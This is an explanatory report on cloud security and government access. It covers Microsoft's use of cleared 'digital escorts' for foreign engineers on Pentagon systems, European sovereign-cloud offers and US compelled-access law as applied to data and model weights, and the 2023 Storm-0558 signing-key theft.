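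The Defense Department required anyone handling its sensitive data to be a US citizen, US national or permanent resident. A security clearance, which is separate, means that the government has investigated someone's background and found them eligible to see classified information. Neither citizenship nor a clearance shows that a person understands cloud software.

The department assesses a cloud service against DISA's guide before authorising it to host defence work. A standard contract clause, DFARS 252.239-7010, then requires the provider to follow the guide, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Department of Defense Updates Security Requirements for Cloud Services* (2022).

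Escorting predates cloud computing. NIST, the federal standards body, had recommended it for maintenance on government premises, where a visiting technician might be a foreigner or lack clearance. Its guidelines said the escort must be cleared and "technically qualified".

### How Microsoft came to use escorts

Many of the engineers who built and ran Microsoft's cloud worked in India, China and the European Union. Indy Crowley, a Microsoft programme manager, had to reassure federal officials about them. He told ProPublica that Defense Department officials suggested hiring US citizens to maintain the federal cloud directly. Microsoft rejected this because, in his account, the labour costs would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government, and it used escorts instead, which he called "the path of least resistance".

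Microsoft began using digital escorts around June 2016, when it received FedRAMP authorisation for some of the government's most sensitive unclassified data. It found the first escorts through contacts at the defence company Lockheed Martin and later turned to staffing firms. One of them, Insight Global, had a team of about 50 escorts in 2025. An escort there said the team handled hundreds of interactions a month with Microsoft's engineers in China.

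### One repair

Suppose a firewall in the Defense Department's cloud needs an update, and the engineer who knows how to do it works in China. ProPublica's account implies these steps:

1. The engineer files a ticket to take on the work.
2. An escort in the United States picks up the ticket and meets the engineer on Microsoft Teams, a video-calling and chat program.
3. The engineer briefly describes the job and sends the commands.
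4. The escort looks over the commands. An escort who suspects harm should end the session and file an incident report.
5. Otherwise the escort pastes the commands into the federal system, which runs them.

The escort was the last person to check the commands before they ran. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said that if an engineer sent a script named "fix_servers.sh" that actually did something malicious, the escort would have no idea. He thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems this way.

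Insight Global's January 2025 job advertisement listed a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as "nice to have". The pay was $18 to $28 an hour, according to ProPublica. Many escorts had recently left the military and already held clearances. Insight Global says it checks that recruits have the necessary technical skills and trains them. The escort who spoke to ProPublica said the training fell far short of closing the skills gap, partly because the work varied so much between tickets.

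A second person improves security only if they can recognise a bad command. An escort who cannot read the code will almost never notice a dishonest engineer's harmful command, which leaves the system about as exposed as if the engineer were working alone. Google's multi-party authorization reduces this risk because the approver is normally a fellow engineer.

Escorts were more useful for keeping sensitive data out of the engineers' sight. Erickson said their main job was to stop engineers from seeing passwords, customer data or personal information, and someone with little technical training can notice a list of names on a shared screen. The engineers had no direct access to the systems, and an escort watched each session, which was also recorded. But the engineers learned in detail how the federal cloud worked, which could help someone plan an attack.

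Microsoft also had safeguards that did not depend on escorts. It told ProPublica that an employee in the United States reviewed requests through an internal process called Lockbox, and that automated code reviews looked for vulnerabilities. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who helped develop the escort system, said audit logs could also alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and called the remaining risk minimal. These measures might have caught what an escort missed, but outsiders can't judge how often the Lockbox review would have, because Microsoft declined to explain how it worked. The escort expected someone to discover a malicious update eventually, but did not know whether they would find it before it did damage.

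### Warnings inside and outside Microsoft

A former Microsoft employee involved in cybersecurity strategy told ProPublica they had opposed the escort arrangement as too risky before it started, but that Crowley and Tom Keane, the executive then in charge of the Azure platform, dismissed the concerns. Crowley did not recall the discussion, and Keane did not respond to ProPublica. A project manager on the Lockheed contract warned a counterpart at Microsoft that the pay was too low to attract people with the "right eyes" for the job. The Insight Global escort raised the skills gap with Microsoft repeatedly over several years, most recently in April 2025.

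The government also received a warning in 2024, when Tom Schiller, a former Insight Global contractor, contacted a Defense Department hotline and several members of Congress about the escort system. DISA's inspector general interviewed Schiller and three other people connected to the company, then closed the case that August and referred the information to DISA's management. Schiller's basic description of the escort system was correct, but ProPublica found no proof for his belief that Microsoft was collaborating with the Chinese government.

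### What the security plan left out

Microsoft's main defence was that the government had approved the arrangement. When ProPublica first asked DISA about it, a spokesperson contacted more than three dozen colleagues and found nobody who had heard of it. After Microsoft suggested searching its security plan for the word "escort", DISA acknowledged using escorts in "select unclassified environments". It said the outside experts only gave advice to authorised administrators, who did the work. The administrators did enter the commands, but an administrator who can't evaluate the advice has little choice except to follow it.

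ProPublica later obtained the 125-page plan that Microsoft had submitted on 28 February 2025. The plan describes "Escorted Access" in a few paragraphs about two-thirds of the way through. It states that a screened operator accompanies any "non-screened personnel" who request access to the government cloud. It does not mention China, and it does not disclose that the unscreened personnel could be foreigners working abroad or that the escorts could be contractors from a staffing company.

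DISA reviewed and accepted the plan. John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer under President Biden, first heard of digital escorts from ProPublica and blamed a failure to ask the vendor "the perfect question". Microsoft had therefore disclosed the escorts but left out the facts most likely to make an official object.

Microsoft paid an outside assessor, Kratos, to review its compliance each year, as FedRAMP's rules allow. Microsoft says it demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. A former Microsoft employee said that paying the assessor amounted to paying for the desired result. Kratos strongly denies this and points to its accreditation for impartiality. It did not say whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreigners.

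*Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that in late 2024 FedRAMP's reviewers lacked confidence in their assessment of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government data. Microsoft had not fully explained how it protects data moving between servers, but FedRAMP authorised the product anyway.

### Other federal agencies

A week after its first report, ProPublica revealed a similar arrangement in Microsoft's Government Community Cloud, which holds sensitive but unclassified data for parts of the Justice, Treasury and Commerce departments. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division had used it for investigations and lawsuits. Microsoft confirmed that engineers abroad had supported this cloud under escort. Rex Booth, a former federal cybersecurity official, warned that AI can quickly analyse large amounts of unclassified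 data and find information that could harm US interests.

Amazon said it did not use staff in China to support federal contracts, and Oracle said it used no Chinese support for federal customers. Google said it had no escort programme and that it supported its sensitive systems with fully trained staff who met the government's location, citizenship and clearance requirements. If so, a provider can staff a government cloud without escorts, although Google didn't say what this costs.

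### No known compromise

Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer stole data or planted harmful code. Harry Coker, a former senior official at the CIA and the National Security Agency, wondered whether the arrangement might help explain some past attacks, but offered no evidence.

Years of escorted work without a known incident are some evidence that the arrangement was secure. The evidence would be stronger if the escorts had been able to recognise an attack, or if someone had published a thorough search for one. The federal board that investigated the 2023 theft of officials' emails from Microsoft's cloud did not mention digital escorts in its report. Sherman and Coker both served on that board, and neither recalled any discussion of escorts.

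In August 2025 the Pentagon opened an investigation into whether Microsoft's staff in China had compromised national security. According to ProPublica, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the investigation would look into whether the staff had put anything unknown in the code. Almost a year later, the Pentagon told ProPublica it could not comment on whether the investigation had found anything.

### New rules, 2025 to 2026

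Three days after the first report, Microsoft announced that engineering teams in China would stop providing technical assistance for the Defense Department's cloud, ProPublica reported. It soon promised similar steps for the Government Community Cloud. It would not say whether engineers in other foreign countries would take over or whether it would keep using escorts.

Hegseth wrote that month that foreign engineers "from any country" should never maintain or access the department's systems. In August the department took a less strict position, telling ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be an acceptable risk for infrastructure support, depending on their country, if they had view-only access. On 27 August Hegseth announced an end to support by Chinese nationals, according to MeriTalk. The Pentagon also sent Microsoft a letter of concern about a "breach of trust" and ordered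 an outside audit of the escort programme. The letter was a warning, less serious than the notice that can lead to a contract being terminated.

DISA's guide changed in September 2025. ProPublica reports three new requirements:

- Only personnel from "non-adversarial countries" may work on the department's cloud systems.
- Escorts must be technically qualified in the code, system or technology to which they are giving access.
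- Providers must keep audit logs that identify both the escort and the escorted person, including country of origin, and record the commands run and settings changed.

Requiring qualified escorts addresses the central flaw and restores a condition that NIST had set for escorts in government buildings. Because the escort enters the commands, an ordinary log might show only the escort's account. If the log includes the names of both the escort and the engineer, along with the full commands, an expert can later examine what a particular engineer did. As with other access logs, the provider could still leave a session out.

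Congress went further in the annual defence policy law that President Trump signed in December 2025. According to GovWin IQ's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025), the law's ban covers direct and indirect access, including maintenance and the receipt of information, even when a US citizen supervises the work. The department must also review its existing cloud contracts for violations. Dudley and Burke (2025) report in *Trump Signs Defense Bill Prohibiting China-Based Engineers in Pentagon IT Work* that Congress must be briefed by 1 June 2026 and every year after that.

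Covering the receipt of information closes a loophole for "view-only" support. An earlier House proposal, Representative Elise Stefanik's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), listed what someone might learn without entering a command: system configurations, network architecture and security controls.

The newest version of DISA's guide, dated 30 June 2026, appears to end digital escorting. InfusionPoints' *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), an analysis by a company that helps providers prepare for assessments, says the guide allows escorts only for physical access by people with no electronic access, such as cleaners and delivery workers. According to the analysis, the guide treats all provider staff with access to the information systems as administrators, who need a Tier 3 investigation, a type of federal background check, at Levels 4, 5 and 6. InfusionPoints warns that providers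 do not control how quickly the government completes these checks, and advises those with unscreened staff to document the gaps and agree interim controls with the department.

These rules apply to work for the Defense Department. Other federal agencies have Microsoft's promise about its staff in China. The rules give no similar protection to an AI developer with an ordinary commercial contract.

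### Nationality, location and skill

The strongest reason to keep engineers in China away from defence systems is that the authorities could pressure them, whatever their own intentions. Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told ProPublica that Chinese authorities have broad powers to collect data, and that a Chinese citizen or company would find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. The security services could question an engineer who already had the job or place an intelligence officer in it. Microsoft's internal rules could not protect an honest employee from such a demand.

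This argument supports a rule based on location at least as much as one based on nationality, because the Chinese authorities can directly compel an American engineer in Shanghai more easily than a Chinese citizen in Seattle. Accounts differ on whether the December law applies to nationality or location. GovWin IQ describes a ban on citizens of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other designated countries, whereas Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025) describes a ban on people physically located in certain countries. European sovereign clouds also use residency rules for staff.

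Erickson saw no extra threat from Microsoft employees in other countries. Crowley had argued to FedRAMP that the government already used commercial software without knowing the nationality of everyone who wrote it. That is true, but a software company can review and test a product before release, whereas an escort could run a command on a live system minutes after an engineer wrote it.

Their objection is more convincing as a warning about what these rules leave out. Microsoft said it assumes that anyone with access to production systems can pose a risk, wherever they are. A background check makes it less likely that a citizen with a clearance is dishonest, but it does little to stop them from making a mistake or losing a password to an attacker.

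Microsoft had escorts with security clearances enter commands for engineers abroad, who had the technical knowledge the escorts lacked. This met the formal requirement because a cleared person entered the commands, but the engineer abroad decided what the system would do. A cleared engineer who understood the commands could have done both jobs, but Microsoft wanted to avoid the higher labour cost.

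## European sovereign clouds and US orders for data

US courts and intelligence agencies can order American cloud companies to hand over customers' data, which is usually called compelled access. This worries European governments, much as the Pentagon worried that Chinese authorities could give orders to Microsoft's engineers. Providers have responded with sovereign clouds, which restrict staff, location or ownership to one country or region.

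### The question in the French Senate

According to the Sénat's *Convocation* (2025), a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing heard from Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, and a technical colleague on 10 June 2025. The questions concerned data that Microsoft handles under contracts with UGAP, the state's central purchasing body. heise online's *Not sovereign* lists schools, town halls and municipal administrations among UGAP's customers.

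The inquiry asked Carniaux to guarantee that Microsoft would never give French citizens' data to a foreign government without the French authorities' agreement. He answered, "No, I can't guarantee that," according to the Senate report that Brussels Signal (2025) quotes. PPC Land notes that he was under oath.

Microsoft would challenge a US government demand for the data, according to Techzine's *As expected, Microsoft cannot guarantee data sovereignty in the EU*. ActuIA reports that the company would provide the data only if compelled.

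An inquiry by France's Assemblée nationale questioned Microsoft, Google and AWS under oath on 13 May 2026 (*Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). Cyrielle Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether the companies would have to hand over French data if a US judge approved the demand. Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, described the company's court challenges and technical safeguards, then offered a written answer. Arnaud David of AWS said the situation had never arisen. Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes of Google Cloud said the company cooperates with judges in every country where it operates, including the United States. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's failure to answer as a yes.

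### The CLOUD Act

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in March 2018, while Microsoft was fighting a US warrant for emails stored in Ireland. The Act requires providers to disclose data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it. It covers companies that offer communications services, or remote storage and computing, to the public. A US court also needs jurisdiction over the company, and may have it over a European provider that does enough business in the United States.

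To get a French company's files from Azure, the FBI must convince a judge that there is probable cause to believe the files contain evidence of a crime. De Bilbao told the French deputies that the crime must be serious, such as terrorism or child abuse, but the ordinary US warrant rule does not require this.

Microsoft then receives the warrant. Investigators don't have to tell the customer, but Microsoft may unless a court has forbidden it, for example because a warning could lead someone to destroy evidence.

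Microsoft can ask the court to cancel or narrow the warrant. The Act has a specific procedure for this if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and disclosure could break the law of a country that has a data-access agreement with the United States. The United Kingdom signed the first such agreement. Otherwise, Microsoft has to rely on comity, an older principle under which a court weighs the interests of both countries. The court may still enforce the warrant.

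A US court can order a parent company to produce data held by its European subsidiary if the parent has "control" of the data. This means the parent has the legal right to obtain it, though some courts also consider whether it could obtain the data in practice. Microsoft completed its EU Data Boundary in 2025 to keep European customers' data stored and processed in Europe, but the CLOUD Act applies regardless of where the data is located.

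### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) lets intelligence agencies target foreigners abroad who are not suspected of a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submit procedures for choosing targets and handling the collected data to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret and can approve them for up to a year. The government can then direct communications and cloud providers to help collect the targets' data without a separate court order for each target. The provider must keep the collection secret, so the customer does not learn of it.

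A French Sénat summary also lists Executive Order 12333 among the American rules that can force a provider to disclose data. The order governs how US agencies collect intelligence but does not itself give them power to compel a company.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continues under existing court approvals and directives until they expire. The last expiry date is 17 March 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). In November, intelligence leaders asked Congress to restore the law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that on 18 November it was still undecided whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal.

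Providers can challenge a directive before the surveillance court, and the government can ask the same court to compel compliance. A provider that still refuses risks being held in contempt. The court ruled in 2008 that it could enforce directives under an expired predecessor of section 702. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that advocates on all sides expected new challenges to fail.

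If Congress does not renew section 702, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, based on probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A French ministry would meet this test because foreign governments count as foreign powers, but an ordinary French company usually would not. The end of section 702 would therefore give many European businesses more protection. The main reform under debate in Congress would not help them, because it would require a warrant only for searching the collected data for Americans' communications.

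### Published counts

US law allows companies to publish the number of FISA orders they receive only in broad ranges. Geraud de Lescazes told the French inquiry that Google's range is 0 to 500 and that its French staff know nothing more precise.

AWS and Microsoft were more specific about what they had disclosed. David said AWS had never responded to a request by giving the US government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States. Asked about secret requests, he said AWS's reports include them. De Bilbao said Microsoft had never disclosed data belonging to European public administrations and had one case involving a private company in the past three years. She also said Microsoft had won a challenge to a FISA order in a US federal court.

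Philippe Latombe, who chaired the inquiry, asked how a company could publish an exact count if some orders are secret. The witnesses did not resolve this. Their figures suggest that US authorities rarely obtain European organisations' data from these companies through ordinary warrants, but outsiders can't check whether the same is true of intelligence orders.

Requests within France are much more common. Google receives almost 15,000 a year there, including judicial and administrative orders, and answers about 80 percent. Geraud de Lescazes said the rest fail for reasons such as deleted content, closed accounts or badly worded requests.

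### The BitLocker keys

BitLocker, the disk encryption built into Windows, lets users save a recovery key to Microsoft's cloud in case they are locked out of their computer. In January 2026 Forbes reported that Microsoft had given the FBI recovery keys for three laptops after a warrant in early 2025. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Gave BitLocker Encryption Keys To The FBI, Report Claims*, the investigation concerned alleged fraud involving pandemic unemployment benefits in Guam. Microsoft confirmed the handover and said it receives about 20 such requests a year.

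Microsoft could help the FBI only because it had copies of the BitLocker encryption keys. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Shared BitLocker Keys With FBI, Raising Privacy Fears* quotes a 2025 court document in which a forensic expert at the US immigration enforcement agency said the agency had no tools to break into devices protected with BitLocker. Microsoft often can't help because the user never saved a key to its cloud.

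Four months later, de Bilbao told the French inquiry that Microsoft does not hand over its customers' encryption keys. She may have meant the keys of Azure's business customers, but the BitLocker case contradicts her statement as worded. A cloud customer who wants to avoid a similar handover has to keep the key on equipment that Microsoft does not control.

### Four European offers

The main European offers differ in how much control they leave to the US company.

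| | Microsoft with Data Guardian | AWS European Sovereign Cloud | S3NS | Bleu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Microsoft | Amazon | Thales, with a 5 percent Google stake | Orange and Capgemini |
| Staff | European residents approve and watch remote access from outside Europe | European staff run daily operations and support | Thales controls operations, and Google has no access | Bleu runs the service independently of Microsoft |
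| Keys | Held by Microsoft or the customer | Managed by AWS by default; customers can store keys with another company | In systems that S3NS operates | In systems that Bleu operates |
| Software updates | Microsoft supplies and installs them | European staff can deploy the software from their own copy of the source code | Google supplies them, and Thales decides whether to install them | Microsoft supplies the technology, and Bleu operates it |

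#### Data Guardian

Microsoft announced Data Guardian in June 2025, within days of Carniaux's testimony. Under Data Guardian, Microsoft staff in Europe control remote access to the systems that store and process European customers' data. If an engineer outside Europe needs access, a European employee has to approve it and watch the session. Microsoft records the access in a log designed to reveal tampering.

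Microsoft's use of a European employee to watch an engineer resembles the use of digital escorts in the Pentagon's cloud, and it works only if the employee understands what the engineer is doing. It could expose a rogue engineer or make it harder for one to act. It offers much less protection against a US court order, because Microsoft employs both people.

#### AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, with its first data centres in Germany. It is physically separate from the rest of AWS and offers more than 100 services, including AI. Julien Lépine of AWS told the French inquiry that European employees have all the source code and can deploy and maintain it. A separate European company manages the service's security keys.

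AWS designed the service to keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world. It also promises customers 12 months' notice before it ends all or part of the service. David cited a February 2026 study by the Dutch justice ministry, which judged that events that could interrupt the service were unlikely, but that risk is separate from the risk of an order for data.

Lépine said AWS had arranged the service so that German and European law would apply first. But Amazon still owns it, and a US court could decide that the parent company controls the data. AWS's best reply is its claim that Nitro, its server design with no staff login, prevents employees from reading customers' data, so they would have nothing readable to hand over.

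#### S3NS and Bleu

S3NS runs Google's cloud software under the control of Thales, a French defence company whose largest shareholder is the French state. Google's 5 percent stake comes with an observer's seat but no vote or veto. Thales has access to the source code and has added security layers that Google can't enter.

Google places each update on an isolated server that it calls a quarantine zone. Thales then decides whether and when to install the update. Geraud de Lescazes said Google does not know what happens after that, because the arrangement is meant to keep Google at a distance.

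Bleu offers Azure and Microsoft's Office programs. Orange and Capgemini own it, Microsoft has no stake, and its services are physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. Philippe Limantour, Microsoft France's technology director, said Bleu can support and bill its customers by itself. He did not know the details of how Bleu handles updates.

European ownership of these services makes disclosure much less likely. An order to Google or Microsoft would be much less useful, because neither company runs the machines. But Thales, Orange and Capgemini also do business in the United States, so a US court might claim jurisdiction over one of them. The court would then have to decide whether the parent company controls its French subsidiary's data.

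#### Dependence on American updates

Thales has promised to keep S3NS running for 12 months if updates stop, but keeping it secure for that long might be harder. Chatelain said that ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, estimates that attackers take five days on average to find and exploit a flaw, and that other specialists had given the inquiry a figure of 24 hours. Limantour argued that other defences can stop an attack even if one flaw remains, and that missing updates would take six months or more to become a serious danger.

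His estimate may be right for a well-defended system with ordinary flaws, but a single serious flaw that attackers already know about would need fixing much sooner. Thales's engineers can read Google's code, which would help them write the fix, but they would be taking over work that Google now does.

Customers can avoid depending on a remote operator by running cloud software on their own disconnected machines. Microsoft and Google both sell versions of their cloud software for this, including AI models. The customer then has to secure and update the machines, and employ people who can do both.

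### France's SecNumCloud test

ANSSI awards the SecNumCloud qualification to cloud services that meet its security rules and are protected from non-European laws. The provider must have its head office in the European Union and keep customer data there. Under the version introduced in 2022, a single non-European shareholder may hold at most 24 percent of the capital or voting rights, and all such shareholders together at most 39 percent. Non-European suppliers must be technically unable to access customers' data, and the provider must be able to operate without those suppliers.

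Google's stake in S3NS is well below the limit. Google Cloud itself, AWS and Microsoft can't qualify because they are American-owned. S3NS received a three-year qualification in December 2025, after about five years of work. The qualification covers computing infrastructure, development platforms and containers, but not finished applications such as office software. Bleu had not yet qualified when Limantour testified in May 2026.

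SecNumCloud goes further than the other European offers because it covers both the software and the company that controls it. Customers still rely on ANSSI's judgement, since they can't inspect the machines themselves.

Article 31 of a 2024 French digital law requires certain state bodies to use protected clouds for particularly sensitive data. A bill that passed its first reading in the Senate would extend the requirement to local authorities. A committee of the Assemblée nationale then clarified which local authorities the bill would cover.

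The European Union has no equivalent ownership rule that binds all its members. Early drafts of an EU certification scheme for cloud services included protection against foreign laws, but governments disagreed and a 2024 draft dropped it. In April 2025 the European Commission announced plans for a Cloud and AI Development Act that would include a common policy on public purchasing of cloud services.

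Existing EU laws restrict the disclosure of data to foreign authorities. The General Data Protection Regulation generally does not recognise a foreign court's order for personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance. The Data Act requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent unlawful access to non-personal data by foreign governments. These rules give a provider grounds to resist a US order, but a US judge may still enforce it, and the provider must then break either US or EU law.

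The EU claims powers similar to those in the CLOUD Act. Its e-Evidence regulation, adopted in 2023, lets authorities in one member country order a provider to produce electronic evidence wherever it stores the data. European objections to the CLOUD Act therefore concern which government gives the order, and under what safeguards, more than whether the order covers data stored abroad.

### Orders to change software

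David told the French inquiry that the law can only require a company to provide data that it can technically access. This is a reasonable defence against an order for existing files, but a weaker one if the government can order the company to change its software to create that access.

US courts have not settled whether the government can force a company to help bypass the security of its own products. In 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI guess the passcode of a locked iPhone. The order relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their powers. Apple objected, and the FBI withdrew its request after getting into the phone another way. In a separate case that year, a judge refused a similar request.

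Secret intelligence orders may demand more. Section 702 required providers to give the government all assistance necessary for the collection, but did not specify whether this included rewriting a product. In 2016, news outlets reported that Yahoo had built software to search users' incoming email on behalf of US intelligence agencies. Yahoo called the first report misleading.

Other governments claim this power more openly. In early 2025 the British government reportedly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption to UK users.

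No publicly known order has required a cloud provider to change its platform to read a customer's AI workload, but secrecy rules could keep such an order hidden. Amazon could technically rewrite Nitro to let its operators read memory. In the European Sovereign Cloud, such an update might also need help from European staff, who could notice it or refuse to install it.

S3NS has a stronger barrier because a separate company decides whether to install each update. If a US court ordered Google to hide a data-copying function in its software, Thales might find it before installing the update. But Google supplies updates continuously, and a function disguised as an ordinary feature could escape review. Isolation from the internet would then make it harder for the function to send data out.

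### Application to model weights

The French hearings concerned citizens' data and the files of companies and public bodies. No publicly known US order has required a cloud provider to hand over a customer's model weights, so how these laws apply to weights depends mostly on their wording.

Under the CLOUD Act, a court would probably treat a customer's weights file much like any other file stored in the cloud. Investigators would need probable cause to believe that the file contained evidence of a crime. They might have probable cause if, for example, someone had copied a competitor's model and was running it on rented machines.

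Section 702 did not allow the government to target Americans, including companies incorporated in the United States, so agencies could not have used it to target OpenAI or Anthropic for their weights. A foreign developer such as France's Mistral, whose models Azure and AWS both offer, would not have that protection. The government would still have to show that it was seeking foreign intelligence, and no court has publicly ruled on whether a weights file would count as the kind of communication the law covers.

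Prompts and outputs fit these laws more easily because they are messages between a user and a service. If a provider keeps them for 30 days to detect abuse, an order could reach that readable text. If the provider kept no copy, investigators would have to get the text from the customer or collect it while the model was running.

An external key can protect a European developer's stored weights from US orders for data. The running model needs confidential computing as well, or an operator that US courts can't easily reach. In May 2026 S3NS was planning to add Google Cloud's AI services before the end of the year.

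## Storm-0558: a stolen Microsoft signing key

In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used one of Microsoft's signing keys to take customer data from the company's cloud. Investigators link the group to the Chinese government. It took the data without any known help from staff and without a legal order, which a government can use to make a provider produce a customer's data.

### What a signing key does

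When someone signs in to a cloud service, a login server checks their password and any second factor, then issues a token that names the user and expires after a set time. The server signs the token with a private key, and other services check the signature with the matching public key, which can verify signatures but not create them. Sophos explains that services can therefore recognise a valid token without sharing a list of all valid tokens.

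The login server signs a token by computing s = Sign(k, m), where k is the private key and m is the token's content. A mail service checks the signature by running Verify(K, m, s) with the public key K. The result doesn't depend on who signed the token, so anyone who has k can create a valid token for any user the key covers. They don't need a password or second factor, because they bypass the login server, which checks those before issuing a token.

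Two precautions that limit the damage from a stolen key failed at Microsoft. One is rotation, in which the provider regularly replaces its keys so that old ones stop working. The other is for each service to check that a key is valid for the kind of account named in the token.

### An old key and a missing check

Microsoft has one login system for consumers, such as Hotmail users, and another, now called Entra ID, for businesses and governments. Each system has its own signing keys. The stolen key was a consumer key from 2016, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a US government panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents.

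Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021 but delayed doing so. The business system rotated its keys automatically, but staff rotated the consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. They stopped rotating the consumer keys in 2021 after a major outage linked to the manual process. Nothing alerted staff to the age of the keys still in use, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains why it also opened business email. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing information about its consumer and business keys in one place, for applications that served both kinds of customer. It gave developers software that checked a token's signature but not whether the key was valid for that type of account. Exchange Online, the business email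 service, began using the shared source in 2022, and its developers wrongly assumed that the software made both checks.

The key and this flaw together gave Storm-0558 access to essentially any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

### The intrusion and its discovery

The group began reading mail in May 2023 and had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. It broke into accounts at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Some of the accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's trip to Beijing.

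The State Department discovered the intrusion in mid-June because it had bought a more expensive Microsoft licence with extra logging. One of these logs recorded which applications opened items in each mailbox. The department had listed the applications that normally did so and written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag unusual access. The rule had produced false alarms before, but analysts investigated the new alert and contacted Microsoft on 16 June.

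An intruder can use a forged token to pose as a real user, but the intruder's software may still behave differently from the programs that user normally runs. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, later advised other agencies to look for unexpected application identifiers in the same log.

Microsoft first assumed that the group had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. On 26 June it realised that its login system had never issued the tokens. It revoked the key in late June, and the group almost immediately turned to phishing to get back into the mailboxes. The group also kept trying the revoked key, which helped Microsoft trace the group's activity because no legitimate system was still using that key.

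Customers without the premium licence could learn much less and had to rely on Microsoft to tell them how the stolen key had been used. Microsoft turned on the extra logging at the Commerce Department's request, but the log didn't cover earlier activity. Microsoft initially told the department that the access had occurred on 21 June, and later supplied records showing that it had begun by 6 June. British victims didn't have the log either, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity.

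### The board's findings

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred" and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. It criticised Microsoft for relying on a customer to detect the theft and for lacking controls that other large providers had.

Google, for example, had moved as far as possible to a system that records each token it issues and accepts only recorded ones. AWS customers sign each request in a way that authorises only that action. Oracle gives each customer a separate pair of keys. The board learned of these practices from the companies themselves, so the comparison depends partly on their descriptions.

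It recommended several controls that would have made this attack harder:

| Control | How it works | Likely effect in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Token records | The provider rejects any token it has no record of issuing | Exchange Online would have refused the forged tokens |
| Frequent automatic rotation | Each key works for a short period, such as a month | The 2016 key would have expired years earlier |
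| Separate keys for each customer | A key can sign tokens only for one customer's users | One stolen key would have exposed one customer |
| A common checking library | Every service makes the same complete check | The consumer key would not have opened business mail |
| Private data in tokens | The provider adds a detail that forgers may not know about | Forged tokens might have set off an alarm |

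Token records don't work for outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login system. Private data can also fail if an attacker notices and copies it, so the board treats it only as a possible warning signal.

The board also recommended that providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, at no extra charge, and keep the logs for at least six months. Microsoft had recently stopped charging extra for detailed logs.

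### How the key left Microsoft

Microsoft developed 46 hypotheses about the theft, including that an insider stole the key when Microsoft created it and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. It found no evidence of a malicious insider and considers one unlikely. But it lacked the logs that might have shown how the key was stolen, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule out an insider.

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft published what it called the results of a completed investigation. A consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, known as a crash dump. Microsoft said a software error left the key in the crash dump, which staff then moved to a less protected network for debugging. Storm-0558 later took over an engineer's account that had access to the crash dump. Microsoft called this the most probable explanation of how the group got the key.

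Microsoft soon realised it had never found a crash dump containing the key. It told the board this in November 2023 but did not correct its public account until 12 March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Microsoft had called the errors "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who believed Microsoft had found the cause might also believe it had fixed the problem.

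The corrected version keeps part of the theory. Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that staff mistakes let the key out of the protected signing system, and that the group then reached it through the engineer's account. Storm-0558 did infect the device of an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a company Microsoft acquired in 2020, and used it to enter Microsoft's network between April and August 2021. The group looked there for documents about login systems and Azure management. Microsoft has no direct evidence connecting this intrusion to the stolen key.

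When the board finished its review in March 2024, it was also still unknown whether the group had taken other keys. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Secures MSA Signing* (2025) quotes Charlie Bell, then Microsoft's head of security, describing improvements against routes "that we suspect the actor used". Two years after the intrusion, Microsoft had evidently still not confirmed which routes the group used.

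### Changes to key storage and rotation

Microsoft corrected the faulty token check in 2023 and replaced its other signing keys. That November, according to SecurityWeek, Bell promised automatic key rotation "with no potential for human access, whatsoever". Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) states that, by then, a hardware security module service was generating, storing and automatically rotating the keys for both login systems in the company's public and US government clouds.

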